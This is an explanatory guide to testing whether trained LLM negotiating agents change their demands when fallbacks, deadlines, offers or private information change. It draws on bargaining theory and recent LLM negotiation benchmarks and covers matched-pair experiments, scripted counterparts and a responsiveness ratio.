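# How to tell whether a trained negotiating agent's demands ignore its bargaining situation

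## What a bargaining situation is and what it means to ignore it

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. A negotiating agent is a program that makes and answers offers for a person or a firm. Most now run on large language models. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses such agents for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, copies of the company's model Claude traded employees' belongings in an office marketplace for a week.

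A trained negotiating agent learns how to bargain from human text, examples and rewards. Training can leave it with a habit of asking for a certain amount. The habit may work well on average and still be a fault, because the right amount to ask for changes with the circumstances.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to do so. In his standard example, a homeowner would sell for £50,000 or more, and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but they disagree about which price it should be.

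### Dividing 100 units

An agent and its counterpart (the party it negotiates with) have 100 units to divide, and they get them only if they agree on a split. The agent opens by asking for 70. This is its demand, the share (or, in a sale, the price) that it asks for at a given point in the talks. A concession is a move from one's previous demand toward the other side, so if the agent later asks for 65, it has made a concession of 5.

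Now suppose the counterpart gets nothing if the talks fail, while a third party has promised the agent a different deal worth 60 units. A party's disagreement payoff is what it receives if the talks end without a deal, so the counterpart's is 0. The agent's 60-unit deal is an outside option, an alternative a party can take by leaving the talks. Negotiation teachers call the best such alternative a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". "Fallback" is a loose word for either a disagreement payoff or an outside option.

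*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued that economists had long been naive in treating the two kinds of fallback as interchangeable. On its analysis, an outside option affects the final deal only if the party would actually leave to take it, and the paper's experiment with bargainers supported this fairly well. An outside option of 20 would therefore do little for an agent that can expect about 50 anyway. This example uses 60 because that is large enough to matter on either view.

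The agent can get 60 elsewhere, so it should refuse any share below 60. That is its reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. The counterpart gets nothing without a deal, so it would accept even a single unit. Every split that gives the agent more than 60 and less than 100 therefore leaves both better off, and these splits make up the zone of possible agreement. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here 100 − 60 − 0 = 40.

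Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests adapted from business-school exercises, measure how well a party does by its share of this surplus and not by its share of the whole. For the agent that share is

(what it gets − its own fallback) ÷ (100 − both fallbacks).

A deal at 70 gives the agent (70 − 60) ÷ 40, or one quarter, of the value the deal creates. The demand looks greedy as a share of the 100, but it leaves the counterpart with the other three quarters of that value. If the counterpart had a fallback of 50, the two fallbacks would add up to 110, so no split of the 100 could satisfy both. The right outcome would then be no deal, and the agent would not be wrong to refuse to give way.

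### What belongs to the situation

For judging demands, the bargaining situation is the set of features that can give a party a reason to change what it asks for. Muthoo's list includes impatience, the risk that talks break down, options inside and outside the talks, commitments and private information. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models against a simulated counterpart, describes each side by its reservation value, outside option, urgency and general stance. Most of these features fit under four headings: both sides' fallbacks, deadlines and losses from delay, the counterpart's offers, and what each side knows.

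The counterpart's fallback matters as much as the agent's own. If the counterpart finds an alternative worth 35, a demand for 70 leaves it only 30, so it will walk away.

Time gives people a reason to settle. Muthoo points out that if neither side lost anything by haggling, the owner of the house could go on demanding £69,000 for ever and the buyer could go on offering £51,000. A deadline ends this, as does any loss that grows while they argue. One side may lose more than the other. An owner who enjoys living in the house is in less of a hurry than a buyer who has nowhere to live.

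An offer from the counterpart is both a move in the negotiation and evidence about the counterpart's situation. A counterpart that quickly raises its offer from 20 to 45 probably has room to go further or is short of time.

What an agent knows determines which of these features it could respond to. In the trading game in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), neither side knows the other's reservation price or whether a zone of possible agreement exists. Each has to find out by making offers. Private knowledge can also justify a demand that looks stubborn. For example, an agent that has secretly lost its fallback may keep asking for 70 to pass for one that still has it.

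However, a language model can know about a feature of its situation without acting on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models bargained over a car sale with ten terms, and in some runs one side received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The informed models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably help them. When only the seller had the summary, the seller did worse than with no information, and the buyer did better. So an agent can describe its situation correctly and still ignore it, in the sense that its demands do not depend on it. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it has "considered the alternative", that is not evidence either way about whether its demands depend on that alternative.

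### A high demand and an unresponsive one

Suppose two agents each ask for 70 while holding a third party's promise of 60. The third party then withdraws its promise, and everyone in the negotiation learns of it. One agent lowers its demand to 55, while the other still asks for 70.

Before the change nobody could have told them apart, and a tester who saw only that stage might have called both of them tough. Only the agent that stayed at 70 shows the sign in question. Its number is the same, but the claim behind the number is not: 70 was a quarter of a surplus of 40 and is now seven tenths of a surplus of 100. (The agent that moved also claims a larger fraction than before, 55 per cent, because there is more surplus to claim.)

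Responsiveness is how much a demand changes when one feature of the situation changes, compared with the change that theory predicts. Theories of bargaining disagree about the size of that change, so when an agent loses its fallback, people can argue over whether a drop of 15 in its demand is too little or too much. But every theory in which the lost fallback mattered predicts some drop, so complete unresponsiveness, a drop of 0, is easier to establish than partial unresponsiveness.

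A modest demand can be just as unresponsive. An agent that always asks for 50 seems fair-minded, and it does well enough without a fallback. But if it is promised 60 for walking away, it still asks for 50, which is less than it would get by leaving. Research on automated negotiation has long called a related type a "conceder". In the classification used in *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016), a conceder gives ground regardless of what its opponent does, whereas a "matcher" reciprocates the opponent's moves.

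Zhang and colleagues compared language models with three mechanical rules that ignored the counterpart. With every offer, each rule gave up a fixed 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its reservation price. The firmest rule took only 27 per cent of the available surplus, while the most generous took 39 per cent. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 69 per cent. The models differ from the rules in more than attentiveness, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of inattention. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, did worse than all three rules.

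The level of a model's demands can also vary separately from how responsive they are to its situation. When Liang and Xu let models from one provider bargain with each other, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's. But the patience that the instructions assigned to each side explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. The models had characteristic levels and still responded strongly to at least one feature of the situation, which is a good reason not to presume that language models are generally rigid.

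Training can also make an agent tougher without making its demands fixed. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled the share of surplus the models captured but reduced the number of deals they closed. The results also became more even between cheap and expensive items, so the researchers infer that the models learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value rather than memorising particular prices.

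Unresponsive demands can hurt both parties or only one. If the agent holds at 70 with no fallback and the counterpart insists on half, both leave with nothing when each could have had 50. If the counterpart gives in, it settles for 30 because of an alternative that no longer exists. If the agent always asks for 50, the loss falls on the party it represents. Delay also reduces what the parties gain. Liang and Xu estimate that it used up 21 to 34 per cent of the attainable surplus in their experiment, although they suspect that the stronger models spent their extra rounds searching for better terms, not just holding out.

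### Signs of an unresponsive agent

The clearest sign, as in the example, is a demand that stays the same when a fallback changes. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate a house sale against copies of themselves in six scenarios, which differed in how good each side's alternatives were and how pressed for time it was. With GPT-4o-mini and a full description of the house, the median price was $225,000 in all six. This was the least the seller would accept, so at that price the seller gained nothing from the sale, even when it held the stronger position. Final prices are weaker evidence than the demands themselves, however, because they depend on both parties.

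Deadlines provide another check if the agent can tell how much time it has left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents running on GPT-5.1 four to six minutes to agree on a job contract. Pairs that were told the time limit only at the start closed 12 deals out of 300, while pairs that saw the remaining time at every turn closed 97. The value of the offers hardly changed, but agents that saw the remaining time were more willing to accept them. A tester who looked only at demands would have missed that response. A tester who hides the remaining time may conclude that an agent is ignoring the deadline when it doesn't know how much time is left.

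An agent may also ignore the counterpart's offers. Suppose the counterpart raises its offer from 20 to 40 in one run and repeats 20 in another. If the agent's next demand is the same in both, it is probably not using the offers. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept to one broad bargaining style against six kinds of simulated counterpart. This suggests that the models may ignore offers, but the styles are coarse (one is "anchor-and-hold"), so a model could adjust its demands a good deal without changing style.

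A concession curve plots an agent's successive demands against rounds or minutes. A flat curve (70, 70, 70, 69) is easy to notice, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent is ignoring its situation. An agent with a fallback of 60 that opens at 62 can concede almost nothing, so its curve should be flat. Some agents also have good reasons to hold firm, such as a public promise that they would be worse off breaking. An agent that concedes five units every round on a fixed schedule produces a steady slope, yet it may be ignoring everything about its situation.

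Fixation on first offers is harder to spot because the demands do change. The first offer acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later offers toward it. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, final agreements followed the first price named much more closely than they followed the two sides' actual valuations. An agent that anchors will ask for more after hearing 80 than after hearing 40, even if nothing else about its situation differs, so it can seem responsive.

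## How demands should move when the situation changes

In the earlier example, an agent that lost a fallback of 60 lowered its demand from 70 to 55. Whether that drop of 15 was enough depends on the kind of fallback it lost. According to bargaining theory, the demand should fall by 30 for one kind and by 10 for another. Some changes in the situation should not affect the demand. So before calling an unchanged demand a fault, a tester has to work out whether the demand should have changed and roughly by how much.

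### Splitting the surplus

The simplest prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field, describe his bargaining solution as the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose the agent gets x of the 100 units, its disagreement payoff is a, and the counterpart's is c. The product is

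(x − a) × (100 − x − c).

The two gains always add up to the surplus, 100 − a − c, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each party gets its own disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. For the agent, that is

x = a + ½(100 − a − c) = 50 + ½(a − c).

If the agent's disagreement payoff rises by 10, its share rises by only 5, because the surplus shrinks by 10 and the agent loses half of that. If the counterpart's disagreement payoff rises by 10, the agent's share falls by 5. If both rise by 10, the agent's share doesn't change, so the agent is right to repeat its old demand.

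This assumes linear utility, meaning each extra unit is worth as much to a party as the one before, so the party doesn't mind a fair gamble. A party that dislikes risk would settle for less than the formula gives. A tester can reduce the effect of risk aversion by telling the agent to maximise its average payoff.

A bigger complication is that the formula gives the share ideal bargainers would settle on, while an opening demand usually leaves room for concessions. Suppose an agent always opens by asking for its disagreement payoff plus four fifths of the surplus. Raising its own disagreement payoff by 10 units then raises its opening demand by only 2, while raising the counterpart's by 10 lowers it by 8. If the agent opened by claiming the whole surplus, its demand wouldn't change with its own disagreement payoff. Opening demands are therefore a poor measure of how an agent responds to its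 own disagreement payoff. Later demands are better, and so is the worst offer the agent accepts, which should change by the same amount as that payoff.

### What waiting costs

Nash's formula does not include time. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, derived a split from an explicit procedure in which two players take turns proposing a division. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round, but delay makes a deal worth less to both players. A player's discount factor, δ, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a one-round delay. If δ is 0.9, a deal worth 100 next round is worth 90 now.

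The proposer must offer the responder at least what the responder could get by refusing and proposing next round, and has no reason to offer more. Let x be the share the proposer claims now and y the share the responder would claim in its own turn, both as fractions of the whole. Then

1 − x = δr · y  and  1 − y = δp · x,

where δp and δr are the discount factors of the proposer and the responder. Substituting one equation into the other gives

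x = (1 − δr) ÷ (1 − δp·δr).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither player could do better by acting differently and neither relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. Economists call such an outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

When both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 of the total, a little over half because it moves first. If only the proposer's factor falls to 0.8, its share drops to 0.357. If only the responder's falls to 0.8, the proposer gets 0.714. If both fall to 0.8, the proposer gets 0.556. A tester who lowers both discount factors together should therefore expect almost no change in demands. As the time between rounds approaches zero, so does the expected change, provided both sides' rates of loss rise in the same proportion, because the split then depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

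Delay can also cost each side a fixed amount per round, like a lawyer's daily fee. In Rubinstein's model, the split then depends on whose cost is lower. If the agent proposes first and pays 1 unit per round while the counterpart pays 3, the agent gets all 100 units. It still gets all 100 if its cost rises to 2. If its cost rises to 4, it gets only 3, which is the counterpart's cost. An agent that held its demand at 100 after the first rise and cut it to 3 after the second would be following the theory exactly, even though it would look erratic.

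A deadline affects demands mainly by determining who makes the last offer. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, starts from a game with a single round. The responder can accept or get nothing, so the proposer takes everything. With two rounds, the first responder would take everything in the second, which is worth δr to it now, where δr is its discount factor. The first proposer must offer that much and keeps 1 − δr, or 10 units out of 100 when δr is 0.9. With both discount factors at 0.9, the same reasoning gives the first proposer 91 units with three rounds, 18 with four, 84 with five and 25 with six. The figures approach 52.6 as the number of rounds grows. Adding one round can turn a large correct demand into a small one, or the reverse, while adding two changes it much less. Telling an agent how many rounds remain therefore doesn't produce a clear prediction unless the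 agent also knows who will make the last offer.

In Rubinstein's equilibrium, each player makes the same proposal every time its turn comes, whatever the other has offered before. So a flat concession curve is correct play if the agent's demand is the equilibrium one, even though the agent ignores every counteroffer. Both players already know everything about each other, so an odd offer reveals nothing new. Ignoring the counterpart's offers is a fault only when the agent could learn something from them. Binmore and colleagues point out in their survey that this equilibrium requires a strong assumption about the players' beliefs. If a player is supposed to propose an even split but has demanded 60 in every round so far, the other must still expect an even split next time.

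### Options that matter only if someone would take them

Muthoo gives the example of an academic bargaining over her wage with one university while holding a firm offer from another. She won't accept less than the other university's offer, but it is far from obvious whether she will get exactly that wage or more.

If a worker's wage offer from a rival employer goes into Nash's formula as her disagreement payoff, she gets more. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued against this practice and defended the outside option principle, under which an option counts only if its holder would really leave for it. As stated in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025), the principle gives a player whose option counts exactly what the option is worth.

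Suppose two patient players, the agent and its counterpart, would split 100 units equally if neither had an outside option. Giving the agent an outside option worth 30 doesn't change its share, because it would get less by leaving than the 50 it gets by staying, so the counterpart can ignore a threat to leave. If the option is worth 60, the agent would leave rather than take 50, so the counterpart has to offer 60 to keep it. The counterpart doesn't have to offer more, because the agent can't do better than 60 elsewhere. Nash's formula instead gives the agent 65 in the first case and 80 in the second.

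Under Nash's formula, each extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to the agent's share, while under the outside option principle, extra units add nothing until the option passes 50 and then add a full unit each. If an option improves from 60 to 70, the agent's share rises by 10 under the principle and by 5 under Nash's formula.

The agent that lost its fallback of 60 lowered its demand from 70 to 55, a drop of 15. Under Nash's formula its share should have fallen by 30, from 80 to 50, so the drop was too small by half. Under the outside option principle its share should have fallen by only 10, from 60 to 50, so the drop was too large, at one and a half times what was needed.

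These figures hold for very patient players. If both discount factors are 0.9, the survey's formula gives a share of 64 to an agent that proposes first and has an option worth 60.

The principle is also sensitive to small changes in the rules. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. The survey describes work by Shaked on bargaining by telephone, where a party can hang up as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That game has several equilibria, and the threat "this is my final offer" is credible in only some of them. The survey mentions a somewhat different model by Harsanyi and Selten in which outside options have strikingly different effects, and it calls the discrepancy worrying.

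The principle also requires the outside option to have a fixed value. Abreu and Manea study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers, so the option's value itself depends on bargaining. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the principle predicts a price of 60. Patient players reach that price if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, any price from 50 to 100 is possible in equilibrium. The price can be low when everyone expects the seller to go straight back to a buyer who has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can be high when the higher-value buyer accepts bad terms to avoid a long delay while the seller bargains fruitlessly with the lower-value one. A standing offer at a fixed price is therefore a much better outside option for a test than a second negotiation.

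### Which rule fits which negotiation

Which of the two rules applies depends on how the talks can fail. In the survey's terms, a party may choose to leave (exit), an outside event may end the talks (breakdown), or the talks may drag on without a deal (impasse). The outside option principle applies to payoffs from exit, while payoffs from breakdown and impasse belong in Nash's formula.

A party can decline to take a poor exit, but it can't prevent a breakdown that happens by chance. If every refusal carries some chance that the talks collapse, a party with a better breakdown payoff loses less if a refusal ends the talks, even when that payoff is well below the expected deal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the risk of breakdown becomes very small. With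 a larger risk, the two parties' breakdown payoffs have slightly different effects. In Osborne's formula, with a 10 per cent chance of breakdown after each refusal, adding ten units to the proposer's breakdown payoff raises the proposer's share by 4.7, while adding ten to the responder's lowers it by 5.3.

When delay also reduces the value of payoffs, a breakdown payoff counts for less, since the party may have to wait for it. If the rate of breakdown equals the rate at which delay reduces value, a payoff of 60 enters the survey's formula as 30, and the agent's share is 65 rather than 80.

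A wage dispute can involve both kinds of fallback. A striking worker's income during the strike is an impasse payoff, so an increase in it should raise her wage demand. A permanent job elsewhere is an exit, and it should not change her demand unless it pays better than the settlement she expects.

A seller's reservation price can reflect either a cost or an outside option, and the predicted price depends on which. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller won't go below 60. If 60 is what it costs the seller to supply the item, the two sides have 40 to divide, and equally patient bargainers settle at about 80. If the item costs the seller nothing and 60 is a rival buyer's standing bid, the outside option principle gives a price of 60. For the case where the seller has a cost, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) predicts that the seller's fraction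 of the gap between cost and value should depend only on the two discount factors. If the cost rises by 10, the price between equally patient bargainers should therefore rise by about 5. But the paper's instructions to sellers described the cost only as a "minimum acceptable price". Someone who reads only that phrase can't tell which rule applies, so a tester who wants to hold an agent to one of them needs to say where the minimum comes from.

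Tests of language models often use a fixed number of rounds. In the exercises that Zhu and colleagues ran, the parties exchanged messages for up to six rounds, and each received its BATNA if they failed to agree. Despite its name, this kind of BATNA works more like a disagreement payoff than an exit, because each side receives it if both keep refusing. Nash's formula is a reasonable first guess here. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes the final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the agent wins, it can claim everything except the counterpart's fallback, 100 − c, and if it loses, it gets only its own fallback, a. Its average payoff is 50 + ½(a − c), which is Nash's formula.

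If both sides know in advance that the agent will make the final offer, however, its demand should fall one for one as the counterpart's fallback rises and should not depend on the agent's own fallback, provided there is a surplus. An agent that did this would fail a test based on Nash's formula even though it was playing correctly.

When both sides commit to their demands, theory may no longer predict how those demands should move. In a game that Nash described in 1953, each side makes one binding demand at the same time as the other, and both get their disagreement payoffs if the demands add up to more than there is to divide. Every efficient split that leaves both at least as well off as their disagreement payoffs is an equilibrium. If there is 100 to divide, a demand for 70 is a best reply to a demand for 30, and it remains one when a disagreement payoff changes, as long as neither side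 would do better without a deal. Nash recovered a single prediction by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide.

### When each side knows only its own value

So far both sides have known each other's circumstances. Chatterjee and Samuelson dropped that assumption in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The seller knows only its own cost, the buyer knows only its own value, and each submits one sealed offer. They trade only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, and the price is halfway between the two offers.

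Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give an equilibrium for the case where every cost and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On a scale of 0 to 100,

the seller asks for ⅔ × cost + 25,

and the buyer offers ⅔ × value + 8⅓.

If the seller's cost rises from 30 to 60, its ask should rise two thirds as much, from 45 to 65. In this equilibrium, the buyers' offers are spread evenly up to 75. If the seller raises its ask p by one unit, it loses the sales to buyers who offered exactly p, and the p − cost it would have earned on each, but it gains half a unit on every sale to a buyer who offered more. These effects balance when p − cost = ½(75 − p), so p = ⅔ cost + 25.

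When a sale still takes place, the price moves by only one third of the change in cost, because the buyer can't see the change and so doesn't change its offer. A tester who looked only at final prices would therefore see half of the agent's response. Sellers whose cost is above 75 never trade, since no buyer offers that much. Their demands have no effect, so a test in that range can measure little.

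If the counterpart's value rises from 60 to 90 and the agent can't know this, the agent's sealed offer should stay the same. But if the agent learns that buyers generally have more to spend than it had thought, it should change its ask, because offers in this model depend on what each side believes about the other.

*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria besides the two-thirds rule. Some of these equilibria capture as much of the possible gain as any equilibrium can, while others capture none. In one family the strategies are step functions, in which an offer stays flat over a range of costs or values and then jumps. In the simplest example, every seller with a cost up to 50 asks for 50, every buyer with a value of at least 50 offers 50, and the rest make offers that can't lead to a trade. A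 seller in this equilibrium asks for 50 whether its cost is 10 or 40, and it can't do better by changing. Asking for 50 would be a mistake if its cost were 60. A test that moves an agent's cost only from 10 to 40 could therefore lead an evaluator to fault sensible behaviour, although the people in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, an experimental study, behaved more like the two-thirds rule.

The exact fraction also applies only to a game with one round. Under the two-thirds rule, trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 of 32 cases the sealed offers reveal a smaller gain, which the rules force the parties to give up. In a negotiation with many rounds, such as the trading game of Bergemann and colleagues, the parties could keep talking. A seller with a higher cost should still tend to ask for more, but no simple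 formula gives the amount. Long talks also give a party a reason to stick to one number and pass for an obstinate type, a player who makes one demand and never accepts less.

### The predictions together

The table gives the predicted change in the agent's share of 100 units, or in its ask where noted. Where the predicted change is zero, the ratio of observed to predicted change is undefined, and any change in the demand needs explaining. For example, an agent that asks for more after its outside option improves from 0 to 30 is responding to its situation, but the outside option principle predicts no change.

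| What changes | Predicted direction and size | When no response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's disagreement payoff rises by 10 | Up 5 (Nash) | The counterpart's rises by 10 too, or both sides know that the agent makes the final offer |
| Counterpart's disagreement payoff rises by 10 | Down 5 (Nash); down 10 if the agent is known to make the final offer | The agent's rises by 10 too, or the agent can't know of the change |
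| Agent's outside option improves | No change up to 50, then up one for one: an option of 60 gives 60 | The option is worth less than the agent expects from a deal, before and after |
| Counterpart's outside option improves | No change up to 50, then down one for one: an option of 60 leaves the agent 40 | The option stays below the counterpart's expected share, or the agent can't know of it |
| Agent's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 (agent proposes first) | Down 17, from 52.6 to 35.7 | Rounds are very short and both sides' rates of loss rise in proportion |
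| Counterpart's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 (agent proposes first) | Up 19, from 52.6 to 71.4 | As in the row above |
| A fixed cost per round changes | Nearly everything, if the order of the two costs reverses | The side with the lower cost stays the same and the agent has that lower cost |
| The number of rounds left changes (agent proposes next, both discount factors 0.9) | 100 with one round, 10 with two, 91 with three | So many rounds remain that the end hardly matters, or the agent can't know of the change |
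| Agent's own cost rises by 30 (sealed offers, private costs and values) | Ask up 20 under the two-thirds rule | The change stays within one step of a step-function equilibrium, or no trade is possible either way |
| Counterpart makes a different offer | Up if the offer reveals a weaker position, down if it reveals a stronger one; no general size | Both sides already know everything relevant, so the offer carries no news |

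## Setting up a test of whether demands respond

A test varies one feature of the situation at a time, such as the agent's own disagreement payoff. If a tester raises that payoff and shortens the deadline in the same run, either could have caused a change in the demand. The two effects could also cancel out, making the agent appear to ignore both.

Before running the test, the tester writes down the change that theory predicts. Suppose an agent and a counterpart have 100 units to divide in at most six rounds, a coin toss decides who makes the final offer, and both sides know both disagreement payoffs. The agent's disagreement payoff rises from 10 to 30, while the counterpart's stays at 10. Nash's formula gives the agent 50 + ½(10 − 10) = 50 units before the rise and 50 + ½(30 − 10) = 60 after it, so the predicted change is +10.

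The written prediction should also name the demand it applies to, such as the one in the third round. A tester who picks the round or the bargaining theory after seeing the results can often make the agent look either responsive or rigid.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two negotiations that differ only in the chosen feature. The easiest way to build one is to write a template with a single blank and fill it with 10 in one version, or arm, and 30 in the other. Everything else stays the same, including the item, the order of the facts, who speaks first, and the model's version and settings. If the better fallback is also described as "an excellent alternative", the agent may be reacting to the praise rather than the number.

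The two arms can be separate conversations with different payoffs from the start. Alternatively, both conversations can start with a payoff of 10, and a message after the second round can raise it to 30 in one of them. The second design is closer to a real change of circumstances, but the other conversation then needs a message too, such as a confirmation that the payoff is still 10. Otherwise, one agent gets an interruption as well as a better fallback.

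### A counterpart that follows a script

If the counterpart is another language model, the outcome alone doesn't show which model caused it. Suppose the agent's fallback improves and the agreed price moves 8 units in its favour. The agent may have asked for more, or the counterpart, which also knows about the fallback, may have offered more even though the agent's demands hadn't changed. If the price doesn't move, the agent may have ignored its fallback, or it may have asked for more and met more resistance. Reading the transcripts only partly resolves this, because after the first message each demand is partly a reply to the other model's last offer.

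Liang and Xu measured how much an outcome depends on the pairing. When flagship models from different providers swapped buyer and seller roles, the split of the surplus shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model took 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer against other providers' models, but 48 per cent as a seller.

Balancing roles and first moves makes a ranking of models fairer, but it can't separate one model's response to a changed fallback from its opponent's. Zhu and colleagues ran every pair of models in both role assignments, six times each, and let each model speak first in half of the runs, which averages out the advantages of a role or a first move. Only the opening demand of an agent that speaks first can't be a response to the other model, which hasn't done anything yet.

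A scripted counterpart removes the ambiguity. It might offer the agent 20, 25, 30 and 35 in its first four turns, whatever the agent asks for, and accept nothing before round five. The script doesn't have to fix the wording of the messages. TERMS-Bench (Zhang et al.) lets a language model phrase the counterpart's messages but gives it no control over prices.

The counterpart's script has to be the same in both arms, even if the agent believes that the counterpart knows about the agent's better fallback. A real counterpart might respond to that knowledge by offering more, but the test measures how the agent's demands change when only its fallback changes. The agent shouldn't know the script. If it knew that the counterpart would offer 35 in the fourth round regardless, its best demand would depend on the script instead of Nash's formula.

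Economists used programmed opponents long before language models existed. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, describes a 1983 experiment by Roth and Schoumaker in which people played 25 bargaining games. In two of the three groups, people played the first 15 games against a computer that they took for a person. The program made different demands in the two groups so that players would form different expectations before they met each other. This kind of learning would interfere with a test of an agent, so each run should start without any memory of earlier ones.

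A tester can also write the history of the negotiation. Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky (2023), in *Stubborn*, trained two agents that had to agree on one of two rewards. Throughout training, they calculated how likely an agent was to insist on its choice after zero to four turns of disagreement. The equivalent with a language model is to supply the first few turns of a transcript and ask only for the next demand, so that every run has the same history. However, the agent may treat the supplied demands differently from ones it made itself.

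### Repeated runs and what to record

A language model's demands vary from run to run, so a single pair shows very little. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies where no effect existed and researchers checked the data up to 100 times, stopping at the first significant result. The simulated researchers found an "effect" in 37.6 per cent of the studies, although the usual significance threshold is supposed to limit false positives to 5 per cent.

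The runs also have to differ from each other. If the model's temperature (the setting for how random its word choice is) is zero, a hundred runs of one prompt against one script will be nearly identical.

In each run, the tester records every demand. The opening demand is the easiest to interpret, but as the previous section explained, it may barely change when the agent's own payoff does. The timing and size of concessions also matter because an agent with a better fallback might make the same demands as before but hold each one for longer.

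The lowest offer the agent would accept is harder to find. If the agent refuses 30 in round two and accepts 35 in round four, it may have refused the 30 only because a better offer could still come. In the last round, no better offer can follow. So in runs where the counterpart wins the coin toss, the script can make a final offer of 5, 15, 25 or 35. The agent should accept everything except the 5 if its fallback is 10, and only the 35 if its fallback is 30. Its minimum should therefore rise by 20, the full change in the fallback and twice the predicted change in its share.

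The record should also show whether each negotiation ended with a deal, the agent leaving, the counterpart leaving, or time running out, because early endings can distort the other measurements. An agent with a fallback of 10 may accept an offer of 25 in round two, while the same agent with a fallback of 30 refuses it. By round five, the fallback-10 arm contains only the runs in which the agent held out, so comparing their demands with those of the complete fallback-30 arm is misleading. Prices have the same problem, since only runs with a deal have one. It is safer to compare demands in a round that nearly all the runs reach.

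### The responsiveness ratio

The simplest summary of a test is

responsiveness ratio = observed change ÷ predicted change.

A ratio of 1 means the demand moved exactly as predicted, and 0 means it didn't move. A ratio above 1 means the agent overreacted, and a negative ratio means the demand moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent's average demand in round three is 70 when its fallback is 10 and 70.4 when its fallback is 30. If the predicted change is 10, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04.

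People's ratios are usually below 1 too. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that people responded about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. The ratio also depends on what researchers measure. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) cite an experiment by Kahn and Murnighan in which it ranged from 0.48 to 0.88, depending on whether it was calculated from payoffs or opening demands, and from which player's.

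The predicted change should also be checked, because +10 assumes that the agent always asks for 20 units more than its Nash share. The agent may instead claim a fixed fraction of the surplus, like the one in the previous section that always opened at four fifths. Here the fraction is three quarters (60 of 80), so with a fallback of 30 the agent would ask for 30 + ¾ × 60 = 75. Its ratio would then be 0.5, even though it took full account of its fallback.

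A second test can settle this. If the counterpart's payoff rises from 10 to 30 instead, the same agent will ask for 10 + ¾ × 60 = 55, or 15 less. The two changes add up to 20 units, as they do under Nash's formula (10 + 10). Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 paper points out that this sum doesn't depend on how the surplus is divided. So a tester who isn't sure what fraction of the surplus an agent aims for can run both tests and compare the sum with 20.

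### When no difference appears

The average demand in the example rose by 0.4 units. Individual demands vary, so the tester needs to know what range of true changes could have produced that figure. Suppose the demands have a standard deviation of 6 in each arm (most of them lie within 6 units of the average). With n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

6 × √(2 ÷ n),

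and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed change. With 100 runs per arm, the standard error is 0.85 and the interval is about −1.3 to 2.1. With 20 runs per arm, the standard error is 1.9 and the interval is about −3.3 to 4.1.

Both intervals include zero, so an ordinary significance test would report "no significant difference" in both cases, even though the demand may have changed. The results from 20 runs per arm are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 to a rise of 4, which is 40 per cent of the predicted change. They do rule out the full predicted rise of 10, so if that prediction is right, the tester can already say that the agent responds too little, but not whether it responds at all.

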